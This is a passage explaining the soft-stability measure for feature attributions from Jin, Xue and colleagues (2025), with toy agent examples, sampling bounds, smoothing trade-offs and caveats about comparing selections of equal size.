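Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use "stability" for something else. They turn a map into a selection of features, such as the most salient quarter, and mask everything else. They then restore up to $r$ masked features at random and check whether the prediction changes. If $\alpha$ marks the selected features and $\alpha'$ is the enlarged selection, the stability rate is

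$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha'}\bigl[f(x\odot\alpha')\ \text{gives the same prediction as}\ f(x\odot\alpha)\bigr]$$

Hard stability requires the prediction to stay the same for every possible addition of features, while soft stability measures how often it does. The saliency map is computed only once, so the soft stability rate doesn't measure how much the map changes.

A map can do well on one kind of stability and badly on the other. Suppose an agent jumps whenever the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ exceeds 0.3. A gradient map of the larger value selects $x_1$ at (0.51, 0.50) and $x_2$ at (0.50, 0.51). The map reverses, but both selections have a stability rate of 1 because either pixel alone makes the agent jump, and it still jumps when the other is restored. If another agent jumps only when $x_1 > x_2$, a program that always selects $x_1$ produces a perfectly stable map. But at (0.50, 0.51), that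 agent jumps with $x_1$ alone and waits when $x_2$ is restored, so the stability rate is only 0.5.

Jin and colleagues estimate the rate by sampling. About 150 masked inputs are enough to come within 0.1 of the true rate with 90% confidence, regardless of the number of features. The calculation needs no smoothing, so the result applies to the original network. On photographs, features selected by LIME and SHAP had higher rates than those selected by gradient-based methods, and randomly selected features had the lowest. On short texts, the differences between methods were less clear.

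An earlier certificate for hard stability required a smoothed network, which averages its predictions over inputs that keep each feature with probability $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1/4$, the certificate covers at most two added features, and accuracy falls noticeably. At $\lambda = 0$, the network receives only blank inputs, so it always makes the same prediction and every explanation is perfectly stable. Jin and colleagues found that a $\lambda$ of at least $1/2$ often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

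Even without smoothing, a high stability rate can be uninformative. Selecting every feature gives a rate of 1 because nothing remains to restore, so it is better to compare selections of equal size. The definition also compares the output for each enlarged selection with the output for the masked input, not the full input. If an agent stands still when most of an Atari frame is masked, and does the same after a few patches are restored, the rate will be high even if the agent was moving left on the original frame. Anyone applying soft stability to agents should first check that the selected pixels alone lead to the original action.
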